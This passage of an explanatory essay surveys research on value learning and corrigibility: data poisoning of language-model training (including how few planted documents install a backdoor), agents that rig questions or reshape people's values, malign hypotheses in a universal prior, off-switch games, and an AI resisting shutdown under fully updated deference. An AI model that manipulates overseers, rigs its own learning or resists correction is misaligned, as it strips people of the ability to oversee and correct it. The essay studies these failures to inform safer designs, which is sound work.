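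Planted text therefore has the most effect where genuine text is scarce. The reference class that best fits the author is people who have written a note for a powerful agent. That class is almost empty, so a few hundred fictional examples could make up nearly all of it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a similar weakness in image generators. Their training data contain few images of any particular concept, so a small number of altered images can significantly change what the generators produce.

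A designer who counts texts can work out what share an attacker would need. For language models, the share may matter less than the number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

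The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they used later training to make models comply with harmful requests. None of these behaviours is a value, and they appear only after a special phrase that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so little other text counteracts them. People have written a great deal about what people want, and 250 documents may do very little against all of it. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the effects survive the full training that turns a base model into an assistant, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German.

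Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something closer to an opinion. They first estimated how much planted text would reach a training set through public comments on web pages, using a simulation instead of posting any. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments, 72 per cent of the planted comments survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives about 0.13 per cent of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open training set (0.067 per cent). Planted adverts were much less likely to get through, because the extracted text doesn't include them.

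Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The planted text made up at most 0.1 per cent of the total but clearly shifted the models towards the favoured company. After training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the larger ones less than 15 per cent.

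A preference between aircraft makers resembles a value more than gibberish does, but neither study measured whether planted text would change a model's predictions about what people value. The effect of the planted text fell after instruction training, which is reassuring for people who use assistants. It is less reassuring for the designer of a value learner, who has a reason to take the prior from the base model, where the planted text still has its full effect.

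One defence is to have a model rewrite the training data. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the cruder attacks, such as text meant to produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Value statements would probably survive too, since "our shareholders come first" looks the same whether or not its author means it.

The agent could also count authors instead of documents. If 300 similar statements appear in the same week, it might conclude that a single campaign wrote them all and treat them as one observation. A campaign could avoid this by spreading its statements over several years. Honest movements also often publish similar material in bursts, so the rule would discount their writing too, and would have discounted many of the pamphlets against slavery.

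A third defence is to use only texts from before anyone had a reason to write for an AI. This excludes later campaigns, but also everything people have learned since, and the views of people who couldn't publish at the time are still missing.

Evidence can repair some of the damage. Even if planted text raised the probability of the lake note to 50%, the agent would learn the truth when it opened the envelope. The damage would last longer if the planted text changed how the agent interprets the note. For example, thousands of published essays that treat an empty world as the natural way to minimise suffering would make the literal reading of the injustice note more probable. Opening the envelope would not correct this, because the note's wording fits both readings.

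### An agent that rewrites the note

The agent with the envelope might prefer to replace the note. Bostrom's replacement, the sentence about larger integers, is already true, so an agent with that goal would have nothing left to do. If the goal referred to whatever the envelope contains at the end, swapping the notes would score 1, while reading the original first would score 0.95.

V(U) in Bostrom's formula should mean "U is what the note described when the author sealed it", so that the goal is tied to a fixed time. No action the agent takes now can change that fact, so replacing the note would only destroy evidence that the agent needs.

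Fixing the time requires a definition of time. Bostrom points out that if designers define it by the movements of a particular clock, the AI may conclude that it can manipulate time by moving the clock's hands, which would be true under that definition.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to follow what someone wrote an hour ago can't affect its goal. An agent told to follow what the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. A third agent is told to follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put its own note inside, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

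A dated note is safe partly because nothing can be added to it later. But designers usually want to answer an AI's questions and correct its mistakes while it works, and the AI can influence those conversations.

### Asking for a convenient answer

Suppose an agent gives an easy value and a hard value a probability of 0.5 each. If it knows which value is right and pursues it, it scores 1.0 for the easy value and 0.4 for the hard one. Pursuing the wrong value scores 0. The agent can honestly ask which value is right, or rig the question so the answer is always "the easy value".

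| Question | Expected score by the agent's later beliefs | Expected score for a proper value learner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rigged | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

An agent that scores itself by its later beliefs prefers the rigged question because it expects to end up believing in the easy value and serving it perfectly. A proper value learner knows that it would have heard the same answer whichever value was right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, its probabilities stay at 0.5, and the rigged question is useless to it. It would give up to 0.2 of its score to get an honest answer instead.

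Armstrong calls the first agent's behaviour motivated value selection, because the agent's present values influence which values it will have later. The agent could do this without lying outright, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until that person is tired, or asking a leading question. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and send itself the answers.

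The agent has no such incentive if its expected posterior equals its prior, whatever it does:

Σ_o P(o | a) × P(V(U) | o, a) = P(V(U))

Here a is an action, such as asking a particular question, and o is a possible answer. The honest question meets this condition for the easy value, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The rigged question fails it if the agent takes the answer at face value, because the left side is then 1 × 1 = 1. Armstrong calls the condition "conservation of expected ethics". It allows an agent to expect to change its mind, as long as it doesn't already know in which direction.

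An agent can also break the condition by staying silent. Armstrong borrows an example from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch about choosing between cake and death. His agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each being what it should produce. It has worked out that people will say "cake" if it asks. Asking would lead it to bake one cake, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5, and three deaths have an expected score of 1.5. So it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. A consistent Bayesian would have updated its probabilities as soon as it could predict the answer.

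Even with this condition, an agent can sometimes gain by avoiding a fact. Suppose it can make either three of the easier thing or one of the harder thing, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier. It expects to find out and then make three of the easier thing, for an expected score of 1.5. If a reliable source offers to tell it that the right value is the harder thing, it refuses, because listening would reduce its score to 1. It does so even though, on average, the news wouldn't make either cake or death more likely to be the right value. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "deaths are easier". He concedes that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, or whether the condition is too strict to be useful.

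### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong and colleagues later turned this into a general theory. They call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift its expected result, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't change. Some processes fall in between, because the learner can influence the result but can't predict in which direction.

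The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker scores 10 by the banker's standard, while becoming a doctor scores only 1 by the doctor's standard. The same learning rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Type of learning |
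|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point by either standard, the child still asks her, even though it already knows what she will say. It then scores 9, whereas the father's answer leads to a score of 1.

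Armstrong and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated robot that could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points at each step. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When the robot knew that she would say banker and the father would say doctor, it walked over to ask her before collecting the money. It scored 9.5, but could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say doctor, it avoided them and took the money. It gave itself an expected score of 4.9, but its real score was −0.1.

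Processes in the middle class can also fail badly, so the simple condition on the expected posterior isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can reverse which side it will want to win. Each colour still has a probability of 0.5 of being the one it should support, so the expected posterior doesn't change. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition rules this out, because the reversal changes which side the agent should support if the coin lands heads.

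Bostrom's formula avoids these problems if the criterion refers to a fact that the agent can't change. Whether Dewey's version avoids them depends on what the designers count as evidence. If they specify that the goal is whatever the programmer says last, the agent can gain by getting the programmer to say something convenient. The agent can't gain this way if they instead treat the programmer's words as evidence of what the programmer wanted before the agent was running.

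One defence is to define the goal by what the agent would have learned if it had followed some harmless default policy. The robot's default was to walk to the mother, so it took the answer she would give as the standard whether or not it asked her, and the strange behaviour disappeared. The designers still have to choose the default and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct their mistakes later must accept some risk that the agent will influence the corrections.

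Another defence, from Armstrong's 2015 paper, compensates the agent for changes in its goal. An agent that pursues the hard value might expect to score 0.4, or 1.0 if it switched to the easy one. When it switches, the rule subtracts 1.0 from its new score and adds 0.4. It expects 0.4 either way, so it has no reason to cause the switch or prevent it. But it also loses the incentive to learn, which was the main attraction of a value learner. It would sacrifice anything it will value after the switch for a tiny gain beforehand, and it might create helper programs that never update their goals.

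### Changing the people

An agent that can't manipulate the answer directly might be able to change the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his present values, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. If the AI judges each step by what Bob values at that moment, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

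This could happen even if the AI predicts Bob's values correctly at every step, because its goal doesn't specify which version of Bob it should serve.

Referring to a fixed time would mean serving Bob as he was before he met the AI. This would protect him if he started out sensible. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist and later began to have doubts, the AI would try to restore his old beliefs. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable. Referring to a fixed time worked for the note, but it suits people less well because they can change their minds, and often should.

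Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an AI could use and find a flaw in each.

| Standard for judging the AI's actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Their values at the end | Ignores every objection they had earlier |
| Their values at the start | Resists later changes of mind |
| The values they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve their values, and still allows some unwanted influence |
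| Their values at each moment, without changing how those values develop | May leave the AI with nothing it can do |
| Their values at the next moment only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Whatever every version of the person likes at least as much as the AI doing nothing | May leave the AI with nothing it can do |

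The last standard is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence, such as teaching or therapy, without having to define it. An action is acceptable only if it is no worse than inaction by the standards of every version of the person that might result. In Bob's case, the sensible Bob and the conspiracy theorist disagree so strongly that only inaction is acceptable. The researchers also group Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition with choosing one set of values as correct, since it relies on a judgement about which version of a person has authority.

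These small invented examples show what an objective would reward, not how often real systems influence people. But Carroll and colleagues argue that some common training methods resemble the flawed standards. A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is in effect using the values those people hold at the end, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

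The problem would also affect any later prior based on texts or surveys. If an AI persuaded many people to adopt values that were easier to satisfy, they would sincerely express those values in their writing and act on them. The next AI would count their statements as genuine, and methods for detecting planted text would not detect the manipulation.

### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

In a 2016 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described possible manipulators that exist only within the agent's own hypotheses. His argument concerns the universal prior, which covers every possible computer program and gives more weight to simpler ones. An agent that uses this prior predicts its future observations from all the programs that would have produced its past observations.

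Some short programs describe an entire universe, because simple laws can produce complicated results over a long enough time. A few of these universes might contain intelligent beings. A program's prior probability falls with its length but not with its running time, so a program can simulate billions of years of history without becoming less probable.

Those beings might work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then choose an easily described place in their own universe and write predictions there of what such an agent will observe. The program "run this universe and read what is in that place" would be one of the agent's hypotheses. If the beings predicted correctly for long enough, the agent would come to trust the hypothesis, and they could then insert a false prediction when it would most affect what the agent does.

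For this to work, their hypothesis must be about as short as the honest one. Suppose it takes 1000 bits to describe the laws of either universe. The honest hypothesis uses another 300 bits to pick out the agent's sensors from everything else in our universe. The beings' hypothesis uses 100 bits to specify where they write. They also have to divide their efforts among the agents they might imitate, which adds another 50 bits if they concentrate on the few that make important decisions. Their total is 1150 bits against 1300, so the agent would consider their hypothesis 2¹⁵⁰ times as probable. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If choosing whom to imitate took 250 bits instead of 50, the honest hypothesis would be 2⁵⁰ times as probable as theirs.

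Ordinary evidence can't distinguish the two hypotheses before the beings depart from the truth, since until then both make the same predictions. The agent would then see its mistake, but perhaps only after taking an irreversible action. A value learner might never see it, because the beings could predict every checkable fact correctly and deceive the agent only about something it can't test, such as whether the author of the injustice note would have welcomed an empty world.

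The most practical objection is that nobody can compute the universal prior. A real system couldn't simulate whole universes to see what their inhabitants write. This makes the argument much less urgent, although a very capable agent might reason about those inhabitants without simulating them, as the AI in Bostrom's Hail Mary proposal is supposed to do. Bostrom wanted distant superintelligences to influence an AI, but Christiano's argument suggests that some might do so even if nobody invited them to.

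It's also doubtful that the beings would succeed, or even try. They would have to know which programming language the agent uses to measure length, and predict its observations accurately, perhaps by simulating much of our universe with limited resources. Different civilisations would want different things, so their false predictions might partly cancel out. And the beings would gain nothing by trying if the agent had a firm policy of ignoring such hypotheses, though the agent would first have to recognise them.

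The beings save bits by concentrating on agents that make important decisions. A designer could reduce this advantage by having the agent's prior give extra weight to honest hypotheses in which it makes such decisions. This might remove the advantage entirely, but we can't tell without knowing the actual program lengths. Penalising programs that take a long time to run would also count against simulated civilisations. But the true description of our universe takes just as long to run, so the penalty could make the agent reject that description.

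A prior based on human texts is much less exposed to this argument, because it gives weight to what people write and not to every possible program. But it covers only values, and the agent still needs a prior over possible worlds to work out what its author meant and what its actions would do. If that second prior is a universal prior, Christiano's beings could mislead the agent without changing the base rates.

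## What happens when the AI acts on a wrong prior, and what limits the harm?

A prior can be wrong because someone planted texts to mislead the agent, or because the designers counted the wrong texts. Either way, the harm depends largely on whether the agent checks its guess before acting on it.

Take the envelope example again, without the lake note. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the injustice note, so the shareholder note has a probability of 1 − p. With the same scores as before, the agent expects:

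- 0.2 + 0.8p from fighting injustice now
- 1 − 0.9p from raising shareholder returns now
- 0.95 from reading the note first

Reading is the best option only when p is between about 0.06 and 0.94. Outside that range, the agent is too confident to give up 5 per cent of the achievable value to find out. The table shows the results if the note is really about shareholders.

| p | What the agent does | Score it expects | Score it gets |
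|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Reads the note | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | Reads the note | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.93 | Reads the note | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | Fights injustice | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | Fights injustice | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Giving the wrong note a prior of 0.90 does no more harm than giving it 0.50, because the agent reads the note in both cases. Raising the prior from 0.93 to 0.95 barely changes the agent's beliefs but loses three-quarters of the achievable value. The agent does not detect the problem, since it expects to score 0.96.

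The thresholds depend on how much the agent loses by reading. If it loses 1 per cent instead of 5, it reads whenever p is between about 0.01 and 0.99. If it loses 20 per cent, it reads only when p is between 0.22 and 0.75. Designers can therefore make an agent more willing to check its guess by reducing this loss, without improving the prior.

### Why a robot might accept being switched off

Switching an agent off also gives it information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is designed to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what a planned action is worth to her. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

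Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot sees a 0.8 probability that the plan is worth 10 and a 0.2 probability that it is worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected score of 8 − 4, or 4. Waiting has an expected score of 8 if the human always decides correctly, because she stops the plan only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never expects to lose by waiting for a rational human, and expects to gain if it thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information.

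But if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting only if e is below one third. If the robot has a more confident prior and gives the good outcome a probability of 0.98, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the robot waits only if the human errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain of its plan's value, it waits only if the human never errs.

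People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, so it gives the same answer whether that confidence comes from good evidence or a bad prior.

Even a rational human's decision may be a poor guide if she lacks information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows which operating system version the code suits, but only the human knows which version she has. It can then be best for the assistant to act without asking in some cases, even though they want the same thing.

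### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake in the robot's model can remove its reason to obey. In the paper's game, the human is equally likely to have either of two sets of values. A modest action is worth 1 to her under both. A bold action is worth 2 under the first and −50 under the second.

In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot treats the bold action as worth 54 under the second set of values. The faulty robot is still unsure which set the human has, but it prefers the bold action under both, so it ignores her order to take the modest action and her later order to shut down. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and the human has the second set, which lowers her average score by 2.5 points per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average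 whatever orders she gives.

Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble, and his numbers can be used to calculate how wrong it would have to be. With the correct formula, the robot prefers the modest action if it gives the second set of values a probability above 1/52. Suppose it thinks the human chooses between the two orders at random 1 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the right one. Then an order to take the modest action is 199 times as likely under the second set of values as under the first. The robot will obey this order if its prior for the second set was above about one in 10,000. If the prior was lower, the robot will dismiss the order as a mistake.

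Always obeying also has a drawback. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot with a correct model and prior does at least as well by acting on its inferences as by following every order, and strictly better if the human isn't perfectly rational. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this freedom to disobey is desirable.

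The harm depends on how good the AI's model of human values is. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot inferred how much the human cared about ten features of its actions. When its model omitted some of them, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

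The prior also affects whether a robot obeys. A robot that ignores its prior and picks the values that best explain the orders so far will follow the first order it receives, as long as some possible values would make that order the best one. This guarantee requires a limit on how large the values can be. A robot that uses a prior may disobey even the first order, because a strong enough prior can outweigh it.

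Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action after hearing only that order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably wrong, so it should continue to obey. The test improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But Carey describes a robot that passes the test even though it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees the human repeatedly choose what looks like a single action and predicts this perfectly, but then repeatedly takes the bad action.

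### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that a robot that accepts being switched off today may stop accepting it as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains this with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely. The AI starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers approaching the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right.

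Suppose the best compromise between these two functions scores 0.5, but the programmers would score 0.6 by pursuing the right one themselves. If these were the only options, the AI would let them switch it off. But it could also resist, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function much more effectively than they could. If this plan scores 0.95, the AI will resist.

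The AI defers to people only because it believes that what they do reflects the right function, and the same belief lets it learn from them. Making it believe that it can't learn the function from people would therefore remove its reason to defer. If nothing could settle which function is right, the AI would maximise the average of the remaining functions, as if that average had always been its goal.

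A sufficiently intelligent AI can also predict where its learning will lead. If its prior leads to values that people don't share, it has a reason to resist correction now, including correction of the prior itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI's only uncertainty about what people want is which colour they prefer.

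One reply to the objection is that the fault lies in the prior rather than in the AI's uncertainty. If the prior gives the true human values some probability, and evidence can distinguish them from the alternatives, the AI will eventually learn what people want. Its refusal to shut down would then be right by people's own standards. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also doesn't find the objection very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is something left to learn.

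The reply is right about the source of the problem, and Arbital largely agrees, since it says that a prior that reliably led to the right values would solve alignment. But people want an off switch mainly in case the prior is wrong, and the objection shows that uncertainty can't protect them from that indefinitely. Uncertainty can still help for a while, particularly if an AI would otherwise do harm simply because it doesn't know what people want.

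### Three ways for a prior to be wrong

The agent may give the true value a probability of zero. Suppose it considers only the injustice and shareholder notes and gives them even odds, but the author wrote the lake note. The author then places four separate orders for huge numbers of plastic bags. If each order is five times as likely under the shareholder note as under the injustice note, the odds for the shareholder note rise to 625 to 1, and the agent becomes almost certain of something false.

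The agent could notice this by checking how well its best hypothesis predicts the evidence. If each order had a probability of one in 1,000 under the shareholder note, all four together had a probability of one in a trillion. The agent would miss this if it only compared the two notes with each other, because both predict the orders badly.

If the true value is on the list but has too low a probability, evidence will keep surprising the agent in the same direction. With enough evidence the agent will correct itself, unless the rival hypotheses make the same predictions. But an agent that starts with p at 0.95 won't look for that evidence, so it may not learn of the error until somebody complains about what it has done.

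The hardest error to notice occurs when the agent has no way to describe a true value. If it can describe suffering only by how much something hurts and for how long, it can't represent the difference between a marathon runner's pain and a prisoner's. It will conclude that people who pay to enter marathons are choosing badly, because it has no concept of consent to explain their choice. This error can also make the off switch less effective. In the earlier calculation, the robot waited for permission only if the human's error rate was low enough, and people whose values it can't describe will seem to make many errors.

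Soares explains how an agent can lose a description it had. Programmers teach a system to make diamond by labelling outcomes according to their carbon atoms. The system develops a better theory of physics, which describes protons, neutrons and electrons but has no basic term for atoms. It may no longer find any carbon in the world as it now understands it, and so be indifferent between all the likely outcomes. Its actions would then depend on the tiny probability that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere.

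A missing value also does more harm as the agent becomes more capable. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's point that an optimiser often sets variables to extreme values when its objective leaves them out. A weak agent that can't represent consent might run unpleasant experiments, but a powerful one could reorganise society without asking anybody.

### When a small error stays small

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for a person who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or whose choices are more or less random than the learner assumes. If a reward function close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour in every environment, the learner can recover a reward that works about as well in new environments as the person does. This doesn't cover a commuter who consistently does the opposite of what she wants,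 because no reward close to her real one would explain her behaviour.

A small error can matter more when a system optimises strongly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to win approval in the training data. Training then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

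Suppose the learned reward is weighted 80 per cent on acceptability and 20 per cent on flattery. A plain answer has an acceptability of 0.9 and no flattery, so its reward is 0.72. A flattering answer has an acceptability of 0.7 and a flattery score of 1, so its reward is 0.76. If the two answers start out equally likely, the average acceptability is 0.80. With λ at 0.1, the system flatters about 60 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.78. With λ at 0.01, it flatters 98 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.70. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a larger λ limits the harm from the error by limiting how strongly the system optimises.

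### Keeping some doubt in the prior

The simplest precaution is never to give any value hypothesis a probability of zero. This takes little computation with three notes but much more with millions of hypotheses, and it gives some weight to every harmful goal on the list. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will ask. An agent that gives the shareholder note a probability of one in a million will fight injustice without reading, just as it would if the probability were zero.

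Designers could also reserve some probability, say 0.05, for "none of these" and divide the rest equally between the injustice and shareholder notes. "None of these" makes no specific prediction about bag orders, so they might give each order a probability of one in 100 under it. After four orders, the agent would give "none of these" a probability of about 99.9 per cent, instead of being nearly certain of the shareholder note.

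However, the agent can't maximise "none of these", so the designers have to decide how each action scores under it. They might reasonably give 0 to acting on either known note and 0.95 to reading. An agent that reserves more than 5 per cent of its probability for "none of these" will then always read first, even if it puts all the rest on the injustice note. This partly answers the question, raised in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), of whether designers can find priors that inherently favour deferring to people.

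If evidence could never reduce the reserve, the agent would keep asking for confirmation even after reading the note, but if evidence could eliminate it, the protection would end once the agent became confident. The reserve doesn't help an agent that can't read the note, because it lowers the scores for both fighting injustice and raising returns by the same proportion. It also can't give the agent a concept it lacks, though it may prompt the agent to ask what is missing.

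### Checking the decision against other priors

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the decision changes. Without the option to read, the agent's choice changes at a p of about 0.47. If the designers' plausible priors range from 0.6 to 0.9, fighting injustice is best throughout, so they don't need an exact figure. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, the decision depends on where p falls within it, which they don't know.

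One response to an uncertain prior is to choose the action with the best worst case. For priors from 0.3 to 0.7, fighting injustice could score as low as 0.44 and raising returns as low as 0.37. If splitting the effort equally scores the average of the two, it never scores below 0.565. A compromise can therefore be the most cautious choice even though it would never beat both alternatives under any single prior.

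When the agent can read the note, reading it is usually the better choice in this analysis. An agent with p = 0.97 expects to gain 0.026 by acting immediately. But if the right figure were 0.85, acting immediately would lose 0.07 compared with reading. An agent that considered both priors plausible might well decide that the small gain didn't justify the risk.

The main drawback of this method is that somebody has to choose the range. If it is too narrow, it can exclude the truth, and if it runs from 0 to 1, every immediate action looks bad under some prior. Designers also can't assume a prior that looks neutral in testing will stay neutral elsewhere. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that a prior built for one environment can favour some behaviours over others in another, even when the two environments differ only in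 how much the future counts.

### Asking before doing something irreversible

Designers could instead require the agent to read the note before any irreversible act, however confident it is. If the agent would otherwise fight injustice, this rule loses 0.05 when its guess is right and gains 0.75 when the note is about shareholders. The rule is worthwhile if more than one in 16 of the agent's confident guesses is wrong. Designers can estimate that error rate from the agent's past record, without relying on its confidence.

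*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, quotes similar guidelines, under which a model should accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance when the consequences might be irreversible. This departs from Bostrom's formula. If p is 0.99, an agent following these guidelines would give up about 0.04 to read the note.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too different from those it has asked about before. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor would. It must be very reliable at each step, because an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe per step has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1000 steps. Since the agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, a confident prior over values doesn't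 stop it from asking. But it could still miss a danger if it can't represent what makes the new situation different.

People also have limited time to answer. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and only asks whether brains matter long after its programmers have lost interest. To ask useful questions, an agent still needs a prior over what people are likely to care about.

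*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows how a prior can make questions more useful. A person teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at various distances. The distance may vary because she doesn't care about the laptop, or because she was concentrating on the cup. Her demonstrations fit both explanations, so the robot says it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asks her to demonstrate again with that in mind.

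The robot chooses its questions by looking for features that vary widely between demonstrations and using a language model's judgement of which ones people are likely to care about. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, these questions helped it recover the right reward significantly better than random questions did. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it won't ask about the laptop if the laptop isn't on that list.

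### Correction that doesn't depend on the prior

Carey also tests a robot that must shut down when told to, whatever it believes about human values. With this robot, the human in his game can order the modest action and then a shutdown. The human scores 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, which averages 0.9 instead of a loss.

The improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the place where the shutdown command works. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then a robot with no fault would shut down too. They could instead offer exactly as much reward as it would expect from continuing once it reached that place. This works if avoiding the button would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the robot even slightly better off, perhaps because it could use the button's parts for something else. Carey wants a shutdown module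 small enough to verify rigorously, in a system with no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't show how to build one.

More recent proposals try to provide these incentives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all the properties that MIRI researchers wanted from a correctable agent in every environment the paper considers. In these environments, the agent can tamper with its reward so that it permanently receives more than twice the highest normal amount, while shutting down gives it nothing. The paper instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety requirements. The drawback is that no benefit to the task, however great, can justify even a trivial breach of a safety requirement.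 Designers also have to define those requirements correctly.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent doesn't have to be trying to maximise human utility. This makes the method attractive when the prior may be wrong, but it also gives more power to whoever controls the switch, whose judgement may be no better than the agent's.

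The transformation doesn't by itself make the agent tell people when to use the switch, or make shutting down harmless. The paper leaves both to the agent's original goal, so a mistake in that goal could still do damage. An agent that fights injustice because it has p at 0.95 might obey a shutdown order immediately, but until someone gives the order, it will honestly report that it expects to score 0.96.
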